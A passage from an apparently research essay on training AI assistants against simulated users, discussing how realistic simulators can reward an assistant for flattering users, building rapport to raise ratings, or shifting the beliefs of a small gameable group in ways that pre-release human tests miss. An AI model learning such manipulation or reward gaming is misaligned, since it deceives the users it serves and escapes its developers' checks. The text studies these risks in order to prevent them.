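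Such checks are easier when the simulated user's state is explicit. A developer could read the private thoughts generated by the simulators in Naous et al. and Phan et al. to see whether the user's opinion rose because the help improved. With explicit beliefs, the developer could also measure misalignment or hold a state fixed for a path-specific objective. This works only if the recorded state determines what the simulated user does next, which the developer can test by editing the state and checking whether the next message changes.

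Simulators are also worth comparing before training, because differences between them may not show up in the reward. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), when simulated users disclosed too much, a fixed agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions in successful conversations, but received the same task reward. Reinforcement learning would therefore have reinforced less careful information gathering. The paper did not train any assistants to confirm this effect, and its benchmark measures whether simulators follow their instructions, not whether they resemble people.

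### Why realism works both ways

A more realistic simulator makes training in simulation more like training on people. If the old simulated users gave in to pressure and people don't, training with the new simulator will stop rewarding pressure. But it will also reward any tactic that works on people and didn't work on the old simulated users.

Making simulated users more realistic can give the assistant an incentive to influence them, and friendliness is a likely example. Kirk and colleagues found that an assistant's friendliness made people friendlier in return, but did not have this effect on simulated users. If a developer corrects this difference in the simulator, and the user's warmth raises later ratings, the assistant can learn to build a relationship with the user to get higher ratings.

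Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval, and argue that scoring an agent's actions by playing out their consequences in a perfect simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning in the real world. An imperfect simulator at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the world that the simulator leaves out.

Simulators can still be realistic in other ways. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator produced a more helpful assistant, and the simulated user's opinion played no part in the reward. A sensible compromise would be to make simulated users realistic in how they write, what they forget to mention and when they lose patience, without letting their mood or trust affect the reward. Developers could still use realistically gullible users to test whether an assistant already exploits such people. As long as the assistant never trains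 on these users' ratings, it can't learn from them how to do so.

### Checks on people before release

These changes do not remove the need to test the assistant on people. Ratings alone can favour flattery, so a useful test would also include the other measurements proposed in the previous section.

Even a large test can miss targeted harm. If 2% of users are gameable, a test with 1,200 people per assistant would include about 24 of them. If the assistant shifted only those people's beliefs, by 20 points each, the average would move by 0.4 points, less than the 2.3 points that a test of this size can reliably detect. Williams and colleagues recommend carefully inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of users that appeared in training, because general tests may not include such users. A developer could look for the simulated users whose ratings rose most during training, then recruit people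 in similar situations for low-stakes versions of those conversations.
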